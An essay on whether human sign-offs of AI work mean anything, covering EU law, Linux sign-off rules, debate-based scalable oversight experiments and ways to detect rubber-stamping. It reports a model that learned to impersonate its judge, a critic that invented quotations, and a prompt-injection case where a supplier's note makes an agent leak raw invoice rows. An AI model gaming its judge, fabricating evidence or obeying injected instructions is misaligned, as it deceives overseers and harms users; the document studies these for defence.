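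In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, along with a review of how the six largest UK firms approve and monitor their automated tools. The firms had processes for approving a tool before use, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

### What the law asks of a human overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Most code reviews and referee reports fall outside this category. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. A separate article requires organisations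 that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

McClune complains that nobody has said exactly how companies should comply with the requirement or how anyone will enforce it. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The complaint about compliance is fair. A provider has to document the oversight measures it built in, and the organisation using the system has to appoint suitable people, but Article 14 does not require either to prove that an overseer examined a particular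 decision.

The strictest provision concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's logs must record who they were. Most rules demand less, but the log would be the same whether two officers studied the picture or clicked "confirm" without looking at it. If both asked the same chatbot, their verifications would not be separate in any useful sense.

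Article 50 of the same law creates an incentive to claim that a review took place. Gibson (2026), in *Human oversight the real safeguard as AI content rules come into effect*, explains that since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI produced it. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Gibson calls the required review "substantive", but that word is not in the exemption.

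Suppose a publisher puts out 200 AI-written news items a day, and one editor spends ten seconds on each before approving it. It is debatable whether this counts as human review. If it does, the publisher can drop the AI label in return for about half an hour of the editor's time. A publisher that admits nobody looked at the items has to label all 200, which may put readers off. The honest publisher is therefore at a disadvantage unless a regulator asks what the editor did.

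Gibson reports that text from supported Claude models now carries an invisible watermark, which can show that the model was involved at some point. But the watermark can't distinguish text the model wrote from text a person has heavily edited. A regulator could use it to find unlabelled AI text, but would still need other evidence to judge whether anyone had reviewed that text.

Data-protection law comes closer to requiring proof. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Under official guidelines adopted in 2018, a bank can't avoid this rule just by having an employee approve every refusal its software recommends. The human involvement must be "meaningful" and not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and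 competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply, so a bank that relies on human involvement should be able to show what its employees do. It could report how often they overrule the software, although a low figure might only mean that the software is good. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. On that reasoning, the law may treat the software as having made the decision even when an employee's name is on the decision letter.

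### Who may sign for Linux

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, does not allow AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. A person must do so, and the person who submits AI-generated code is responsible for reviewing all of it. The project also asks contributors to name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

"Signed-off-by" certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It is not mainly a statement about quality, which makes the rule easy to misread. Reviewers use another line, "Reviewed-by", to declare that they have done a technical review and know of no problem serious enough to keep the change out. In the same declaration, they state that they do not guarantee the code will work.

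Nobody has to prove that the review happened. Maintainers rely on knowing the people who send them changes, and a contributor who signs careless work will find it harder to get later submissions accepted. This may work well among people who have dealt with one another for years, but it offers much less protection against a stranger who has a model write both the code and the answers to the maintainers' questions.

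Kim, Deng and colleagues note that ICML similarly made reviewers fully responsible for the content of their reviews, whatever AI tools they used. Under both rules, a named person is responsible for mistakes, but there is no check on whether that person looked for them.

### Is liability enough without a check?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argues that such policies can also do harm by legitimising the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer doubts about its software by pointing out that an official has the final say. When the software fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official.

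The experiments on people who check AI work support the first part of this argument. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and they would still have satisfied a rule that a person must approve every command. It is harder to establish whether such rules cause organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. An agency under pressure to cut costs might have bought the same software without any human involvement.

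Before using an algorithm, agencies would have to show under Green's proposal that it is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could examine their case. An agency could not count a permission prompt as a safeguard until it had tested how many bad commands its staff refused.

The usual reply is that a signature is worth having even if the signer checked nothing, because it settles who is liable. There is a good argument for this. If accountants must pay for mistakes in the accounts, the law need not specify whether they find them by reading every page, hiring an assistant or running a model. Accountants have a reason to choose the method that works best for the money, and clients have someone to sue if it fails. Requiring accountants to read everything themselves might even force them to use a worse method.

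But this works only if somebody discovers the fault, can trace it to the approval, and can make the signer bear a substantial part of the loss. The court orders met the first two conditions because opposing lawyers read them closely. A developer who approved a security hole may have left the company by the time anyone finds it.

How much of the loss the signer bears depends on the job. A developer usually has no licence to lose, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so an injured customer would normally sue the company whether or not the developer had signed off. The approval then mostly helps the company decide which employee to blame. The threat of blame may still make the developer more careful, but it has little effect on someone who has to approve 30 changes in a morning and gets into trouble for delaying them.

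Liability can counter that pressure only if the overseer faces worse consequences for approving a bad decision than for delaying a good one. An overseer who gets a complaint for every delay, and hears about a wrongful approval once in five years, will learn to approve. A court can still use the signature to identify a witness, but that person may be able to say very little about the decision.

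## Scalable oversight proposals that depend on a human judge

A workplace approval usually decides what happens to one piece of work. When a company trains an AI model on people's verdicts, each verdict also affects how the model behaves afterwards. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade or compare a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more common. The OpenAI contractors who passed their grading to an AI were supplying such verdicts.

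Training AI on human grades works only if the graders can tell good answers from bad ones. Few people can judge a very long proof or a large program, so graders may reward answers that merely look right. Scalable oversight proposals try to solve this by giving the human judge help from AI.

### Where the person's judgement enters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Because Alice is rewarded for winning,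 she has a reason to bring up the passport, so the judge doesn't have to think of it.

In debate, a human judge gives the verdict, and only during training. Afterwards the model can answer questions without a debate. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If judges instead believe good lies, training will make the model better at lying.

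Theorists have since worked out what debate could achieve with an ideal judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both represent human judgement as an oracle, a function that answers any question and, unlike a person, never gets tired. They aim to solve hard problems while consulting the oracle only a few times. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that debate had made a system safe, lists good human input as a key assumption. The people, or models simulating them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually get.

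Model-written critiques are simpler. One model answers, and another model or a second copy of the first lists faults in the answer. A person then judges which of the alleged faults are real and grades the answer accordingly. This assumes that checking an objection is easier than thinking of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also made up problems.

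Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, works in rounds. People first train models on tasks they can judge unaided. Those models then help them judge harder tasks, and the resulting verdicts train the next models. For example, someone who couldn't assess a 300-page engineering report alone might have one model check the calculations and another summarise the evidence, then grade the report. People grade the work in every round, but after the first they rely on the previous round's models being trustworthy, so an error in an early round can distort all the later ones.

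Sandwiching tests scalable oversight methods on a task that experts can do well but non-experts can't do well alone. Non-experts attempt the task with help from an AI model, and researchers compare the results with the experts' answers. The test relies on human judgement in both the non-experts' final answers and the experts' grading. It assumes that the experts are right and that the non-experts made their own decisions.

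### What happened when researchers tried debate

The judge in the first debate experiment was a small neural network, not a human. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

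Early tests on people were less encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes work from 2022 in which debate did not make judges more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result by hiding the evidence from the judge. Their judges answered questions about a science fiction story that only the debaters had read. The debaters were also human, and many were from New York University's debate team. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, a setup researchers call consultancy.

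Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They were university employees who competed on a leaderboard and were paid by the hour regardless of their score. Even so, in a third of their mistakes, they had ended the session too early, before anyone could challenge their final reasoning.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with AI models and again hid the story from the judges. They trained 30 paid annotators and kept the 21 who agreed best with others and explained their decisions well. These 21 did better than model judges.

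The table compares both experiments with two newer ones. Where researchers asked the same judges before and after a debate, the "no help" column gives their score before the debate.

| Experiment | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | University employees | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Trained annotators | 60% | 78% | 88% |
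| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Screened online participants | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Online participants | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 77% | 79% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 paid participants through Prolific for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They judged factual claims about the disease after reading arguments by GPT-4o. Debate beat consultancy by ten points, but the comparison somewhat favoured debate, because all 68 people took part in the consultancies and the researchers then picked 51 of them to judge the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement.

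Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement was statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance, so it would have risen to about 50% even if everyone had tossed a coin after the debate. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged.

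Debate seems to help people, but ordinary participants are far less reliable than the trained annotators in the 2024 study. Much of that gap may come from the task, because Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote passages from the story that the judge knew to be genuine, which gave the judge evidence as well as arguments.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations with AI models, people with little confidence in their initial view were as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. In a debate, an opponent might have exposed the falsehoods. The result still adds a reason for caution, because scalable oversight is meant for questions on which the judge has little basis for confidence.

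The results for model judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a single critique may do as well as a full debate.

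In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own. In the sampled correct verdicts, one judge model had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's claims, which is similar to automation complacency in people.

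### When the judge asks a model

A debate judge can paste the transcript into a chatbot and submit whatever verdict it gives. The theorems about oracles would still hold, since they don't require the oracle to be human, but they would guarantee answers that are correct according to the chatbot rather than the judge.

Letting a chatbot judge the debate in the person's place is most harmful if the chatbot runs on the same model as the debaters. Suppose the model, asked directly, gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A person who reads the debates picks the right side 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Another copy of the model, judging the same debates, picks the answers it would have given anyway. The copy is right more often than the person, but it catches none of the model's 20 mistakes, while the person catches 14.

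| Judge | Accuracy of the verdicts | Model's mistakes caught | Accuracy when judge and model agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | 70% | 14 of 20 | 90% |
| Copy of the model | 80% | 0 of 20 | 80% |

The person's verdicts are less accurate than the other judge's, but they contain information that the model didn't already have. This makes the person the better choice, even though comparing accuracy alone would favor the other judge.

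The example is an extreme case, since in practice a debate might change the copy's judgment, but the evidence suggests a similar problem. According to Carro and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge and the debaters were the same model. The GPT models in Cuadron and Gupta's code review experiment were also especially lenient towards their own faulty work.

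A judge who is given critiques can delegate by endorsing them unread, which makes the critic the judge. This may do little harm if the critic is good. In the three pairings where critiques helped, Elasky and colleagues' judges ended up about as accurate as the critic, so most of their gain came from the critic's own judgement. Delegation does more harm if the critic has learned to persuade. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic against a deliberately weakened model judge, and the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution it was criticising. The judge often accepted them. A person who looked for the quoted line in the solution would have seen at once that it wasn't there.

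If the non-expert in a sandwiching test hands in the model's answer, the test measures only the model, and the researchers may credit their oversight method with the model's own ability. They can guard against this by also testing the model alone and checking whether the person and the model do better together. If the expert also has the same model do the grading, it is grading its own work, and no comparison within the experiment will reveal its errors. In recursive reward modelling, a person who submits a helper model's verdict as their own passes the helper's mistakes on to the next model. After several such rounds, the records would show human grades at every stage even though the models had made all the decisions.

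Delegation is much less harmful when the judging model is separate from the one being judged and has been tested on similar cases with known answers. Rahman and colleagues even found a reason to prefer it. After a debate, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. A developer could reasonably use such a model for similar claims, after checking that it doesn't share the debaters' mistakes.

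When judges secretly delegate to AI, the developer can't do that check. Judges will probably use whichever chatbot they already have, which could easily be the developer's own product if the developer is a large AI company. The developer might therefore pay people for an independent evaluation of its model and receive one produced by that same model.

Secret delegation can also undermine the remedy of using several judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, majority votes by small groups of people rose from 43.1% correct before a debate to 62.5% after it. But panels of AI judges did not become reliably more accurate when the researchers enlarged them from three to seven. If seven people all consult the same chatbot, their majority vote may be little more reliable than one person's judgment.

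### Human labels that are already machine-made

Many of the people who label data for AI research work unsupervised on crowdsourcing websites for a small fee per task, so they had a reason to use chatbots as soon as chatbots became good enough. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. That figure is old, and it concerns writing rather than judging.

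Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 said they had seen AI-generated responses. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion. More than half of the 44 excluded the suspect responses, but six kept them in the data without marking them.

The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed something, so we can't infer from it what share of responses came from AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, which suggests that others missed it. An AI-produced debate verdict would be even harder to recognise, because a choice between A and B has no writing style to judge by. The problem could affect oversight data fairly directly, since 58 of the 100 researchers had used crowd workers to evaluate AI models' output and 38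 had used them to train models.

Carro and colleagues recruited their judges on Prolific and told them not to consult chatbots, books or the internet. The judges' low scores suggest that most of them complied. The main commercial models in the study picked the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, so participants who had asked a chatbot at the start would probably have scored well above the judges' 41%. Scores can give this reassurance only when people do worse than the models, and excellent scores would have been more suspicious.

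*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to look for copied labels without knowing the right answers. The researcher has a language model label the same items. Then, among items the model labelled the same way, the researcher measures how much more often two workers' labels match when they are for the same item than when they are for different items.

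For example, suppose careful readers would agree with 70% of the model's "offensive" labels, and each worker judges these comments correctly 90% of the time. Two such workers give the same label to the same comment 82% of the time, but their labels for two different comments match only 55% of the time. Each worker's score is the difference, 0.27. A worker who copies the model calls every one of these comments offensive, which matches a careful colleague's label 66% of the time in both comparisons, so the copier scores zero.

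The score measures what a worker adds to the model's answers. An honest worker who happened to agree with the model on everything would also score zero. That might be an unfair basis for pay, but it is useful for oversight, where people are employed to supply judgements the model couldn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two real sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, and it performed better than the alternatives on groups that mixed different kinds of worker. It is best at catching people who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. It works less well if workers use a different model from the researcher's, because the two models' labels may be related in ways that the researcher's sample doesn't capture. It also can't be relied on to detect someone who forms a view and then lets the chatbot change it, as automation bias would lead them to do.

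### How careless approvals become training data

If a company trains an agent on its users' approvals, careless approvals can set off the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues described, in which each version's work becomes easier to approve unread. Carelessness does less damage if it is random. The careful reviewer in the earlier example approved 95% of sound work and 30% of faulty work, so sound work was rewarded 65 percentage points more often. With the approximate rates from Anthropic's permission prompts, 97% and 86%, the gap shrinks to 11 points. A developer could still learn which work was better, but would need roughly 20 times as many verdicts to be equally sure. If approvals depend on something other than quality, such as a confident tone, collecting more of them only reinforces that tone in the model.

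Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while approving a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Judges who rubber-stamp answers make the second kind of error.

Kenton and colleagues measured roughly half of this loop, with an AI model in place of the careless person. They trained a model on difficult maths problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in training. At first the solutions improved, but then the share of correct ones fell while the judge's approval kept rising.

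The model had learned to write text that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did later. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers never altered the judge, so the solutions it was reading must have caused the change. A company's human reviewers could likewise check less, even if they were no more tired or reluctant than before, because the work they were reviewing had become more effective at discouraging checks.

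Adding a critic prevented most of this. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak instead of declining. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critic's messages, because otherwise the critic won by being long-winded. They expect debate training to teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The experiment is good evidence that a critic can protect a weak judge that reads what the critic writes, at least in mathematics, but it is little evidence about a person who approves without reading either side.

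### Designed to need little human effort

Supporters of these methods can reply that they never planned to have people judge everything. In 2018, Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human time is expensive and proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Developers would check the predictor by showing the same debates to people and comparing the verdicts.

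Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved how little a judge might need to read. In one version, Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob named, then Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it. An organisation that needed so few judgements could give people time to make them carefully.

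But if the judge gets that one step wrong, the whole debate comes out wrong. The judge in the theorem is a simple machine that checks the step by a fixed rule. A dispute over whether a sentence would mislead an ordinary reader may never reduce to a step that simple, and a hurried human judge would be tempted to ask a chatbot about it.

Training a predictor on human verdicts makes it harder to notice when judges secretly rely on a chatbot. Suppose people judge 10,000 debates and a predictor trained on their verdicts judges a million more, about 100 for each human verdict. If many of the 10,000 verdicts came from a chatbot, the predictor will learn to imitate the chatbot. If the developer then checks the predictor against new verdicts from the same people, many of whom still use the chatbot, the two will agree well because both reflect the chatbot's judgments.

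Some developers openly use AI verdicts instead of human ones. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model grades the answers and its grades become the reward. Kenton and colleagues think this could become a dominant way to train models on tasks without known answers, and that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. This is more honest than collecting AI verdicts under people's names. It is also safer in one respect, because the developer chooses the judge, can test it, and knows to watch for ways the new model exploits it.

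The developer still needs a way to find out when the judge is wrong. Kenton and colleagues could see that approval no longer matched correctness because they had the answers to the maths problems. An essay or a research plan may have no answer key, and the only independent check may be the verdicts of a few people who actually read the work. A developer who relies on AI feedback can manage with far fewer human verdicts, but the problem is more serious if a model produced those few too.

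## Measures meant to make a sign-off mean something again

An organisation that depends on a few real human verdicts has to check whether it is getting them. Rubber-stamping and delegating a review to a model call for different tests, because a reviewer who rubber-stamps lets every fault through, while one who delegates still stops the faults the model catches. Some measures detect neither, but make people more likely to read the work.

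### Planting known faults

Airports have run the best-documented programme of seeded errors. In threat image projection, an X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the system added the item. Real bombs almost never turn up, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see, so the added pictures keep screeners in practice as well as testing them. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of these pictures must retrain.

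Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50% higher odds of catching a real item. But the planted images were easier to find than the real items, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

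The scores also separated good screeners from bad ones only after many plants. About 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first impression, but 0.9 is a better standard for decisions about someone's job. Reaching it would have taken 357 plants per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any of them saw. The number rose because average scores climbed above 90%, which left little difference between screeners to measure. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the pictures.

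A software team often has a simpler question, such as whether a reviewer catches about 70% of faults or about 30%. Fifteen planted faults are enough to tell. If the team passes anyone who finds at least eight, a 70% reviewer fails about 5% of the time and a 30% reviewer passes about 5% of the time. With 31 faults and a pass mark of 16, both error rates are just below 1%. Telling a 70% reviewer from a 60% reviewer with 5% error rates would take about 240 faults.

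Even fifteen planted changes take a long time to accumulate in code review. The airport's screeners each saw an average of 345 planted items per half-year because they each looked at roughly 12,000 bags. A developer who reviews 20 changes a week, one of them planted, needs 15 weeks to reach fifteen. Pooling the results of ten developers gives the team's average in under two weeks, but doesn't show which developers are reading the changes.

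Somebody also has to write faults that look natural and make sure none reaches customers. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), professional screeners rated 34% of a sample of planted airport X-ray images as unrealistic. In some, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot such images can score well without searching properly. To measure false rejections, a team also needs some changes it knows are sound.

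Companies that hire online workers to label data also use seeded errors, in the form of test questions with known answers. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had workers draw boxes around the faces in photographs, and accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. They tried paying more for crowded photographs, paying bonuses afterwards, splitting the task up, and having workers improve one another's answers, but none of these helped. Test questions with immediate feedback did help, and the best version, which added warnings and bonuses, made the boxes 7.5% more accurate than no test questions. But in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that workers who pool their information can infer which questions are tests, because the supply of test questions is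 limited. Ghanem recommends keeping planted faults secret and rotating them.

Seeded errors can catch reviewers who approve changes without checking them, but they are poor at catching reviewers who delegate the check to an AI. A reviewer who pastes every change into a model that catches 70% of the planted faults will pass the fifteen-fault test 95% of the time. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports an attention check that two AI models passed but only 24% of crowd workers passed, so in that study a pass could have been a reason to suspect AI use. A team could plant faults that models tend to miss, such as breaches of an unwritten company rule, but this test would also fail honest newcomers who had read the change but didn't know the rule.

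### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

People who see an AI's answer first often adopt its mistakes, so a review tool could hide the AI's verdict until reviewers have recorded their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other forced pauses, a 30-second wait and a button people had to press to see the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

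| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forced pause | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The pauses recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all the meals, including those the AI got right, people with and without a pause were about equally accurate. None of the three pauses did significantly better than the others, so the experiment supports making people think first but doesn't favor any particular way of doing it.

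Participants found the versions with pauses more complex and liked them slightly less, though chance could explain the difference in liking. People who trusted the AI more and liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which should worry a company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction more than those ratings do. The added time may be small. In a radiology experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) found that requiring a provisional decision before showing the AI's finding did not make people spend longer on the task.

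Requiring reviewers to record a verdict before they see the AI's reduces automation bias, but it can't show whether they reviewed the change themselves. They can type "looks fine" without opening it, or get their verdict from a private chatbot. Honest first verdicts would still help a company measure how often its people catch what its AI misses.

### Showing people what an action will do

Even a careful reader may not have the facts needed to judge an AI agent's permission prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the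 prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 such requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four designs. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth combined the same facts as the third into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the supporting events and left the volunteer to decide whether the action was allowed.

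| Design | Harmful requests approved, out of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, out of 120 | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 1.7 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 52 | 108 | 2.1 | 23 s |
| Instructions and full log | 39 | 105 | 2.7 | 39 s |
| Consequence statement | 29 | 103 | 3.6 | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. After statistical adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With 20 people per design, the experiment can't rule out that the statement worked no better than the log. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 out of 30 with each design.

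The consequence statement took twice as long as the short description, and volunteers rated the work as considerably more demanding. Someone who answers 60 prompts a day would spend about 17 more minutes on them and might stop reading. Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among routine ones, approved it 86% of the time, while volunteers here who saw the short description approved 55% of harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues haven't tested what happens when the consequence statement is wrong, and people may well believe it.

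The statements rely on a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and can also block actions itself. In separate test cases, it blocked 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 legitimate actions, including those it blocked for lack of evidence. It was therefore about 16 times as likely to approve a legitimate action as a violation, but this likelihood ratio isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' because the cases were scripted and had complete logs. When parts of the logs were missing, blocking every uncertain action cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed to 77%. The researchers suggest letting the program decide the clear cases and sending people the uncertain ones, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

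### Fewer decisions, and a second look at some of them

People who face fewer decisions can spend longer on each. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they do engage with larger decisions. Ghanem proposes that a person set limits in advance, let the machine act alone within them and audit a sample of the results. For example, the machine could block a suspicious internet address as long as the block expires automatically. Ghanem's untested hypothesis is that at high volume this will catch more errors than having people approve every action.

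Whether the prediction holds probably depends on how people choose the sample. Suppose 100 changes arrive in a day and the reviewer has 100 minutes. At a minute each, the reviewer catches 5% of the faults. At ten minutes each, the reviewer examines only ten changes but catches 60% of the faults in them. If those ten are a random sample, the reviewer catches 6% of all the faults, which is hardly better. If they are the ten riskiest and contain half of all the faults, the reviewer catches 30%. Reviewing fewer changes helps if the organisation can tell where the faults are likely to be.

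Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers before their attention fades. The airport's screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Rotation would be harder in code review, because each new reviewer would first have to understand the project.

A random sample can also show how good the approvals are, if an independent second reviewer examines the changes without seeing the first review. This takes longer than planting faults, because real faults are rarer. Suppose 10% of submitted changes are faulty and the second reviewer catches 70% of the faults that got through. In a sample of 20 approvals, the second reviewer has a 77% chance of finding at least one fault if the first reviewer approves everything, and still a 37% chance if the first reviewer is careful and also catches 70% of faults. One bad result therefore proves little about a person. But because the faults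 are real, the organisation learns about kinds of fault that it wouldn't have thought to plant. It learns much less if the second reviewer secretly consults the same model as the first.

Asking reviewers to defend their verdicts aloud can expose both approvals given without a real review and reviews handed to an AI. A colleague picks one of that morning's approvals and asks what the change does, what the reviewer tried, and how they would fix it if it broke. Someone who pasted in a verdict will struggle to answer. They could prepare by studying the AI's summary, but then they would learn something about the change. A written defence is much weaker evidence because a model can write it. There seem to be no trials of spoken or written defences in code review. Spoken questioning also takes up two people's time and favours confident talkers, and a reviewer who can explain a change may still have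 missed a fault in it.

### Logs and labels once people know they count

Review tools can record how long someone had a change open, which files they viewed and whether they copied the text. Researchers who recruit participants online already use similar evidence. Respondents to the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues noticed unusually fast answers. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a study that banned AI and also flagged participants who selected and copied the text they were supposed to judge. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Copying only hints at delegation, since a developer may copy a function's name to search for it.

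A very short reading time is strong evidence that nobody read a long change, but a long time is only weak evidence of reading, because the reviewer may have left the page open while doing something else. If a company starts rewarding long reading times, reviewers will produce them, and careful reviewers who read quickly will look bad.

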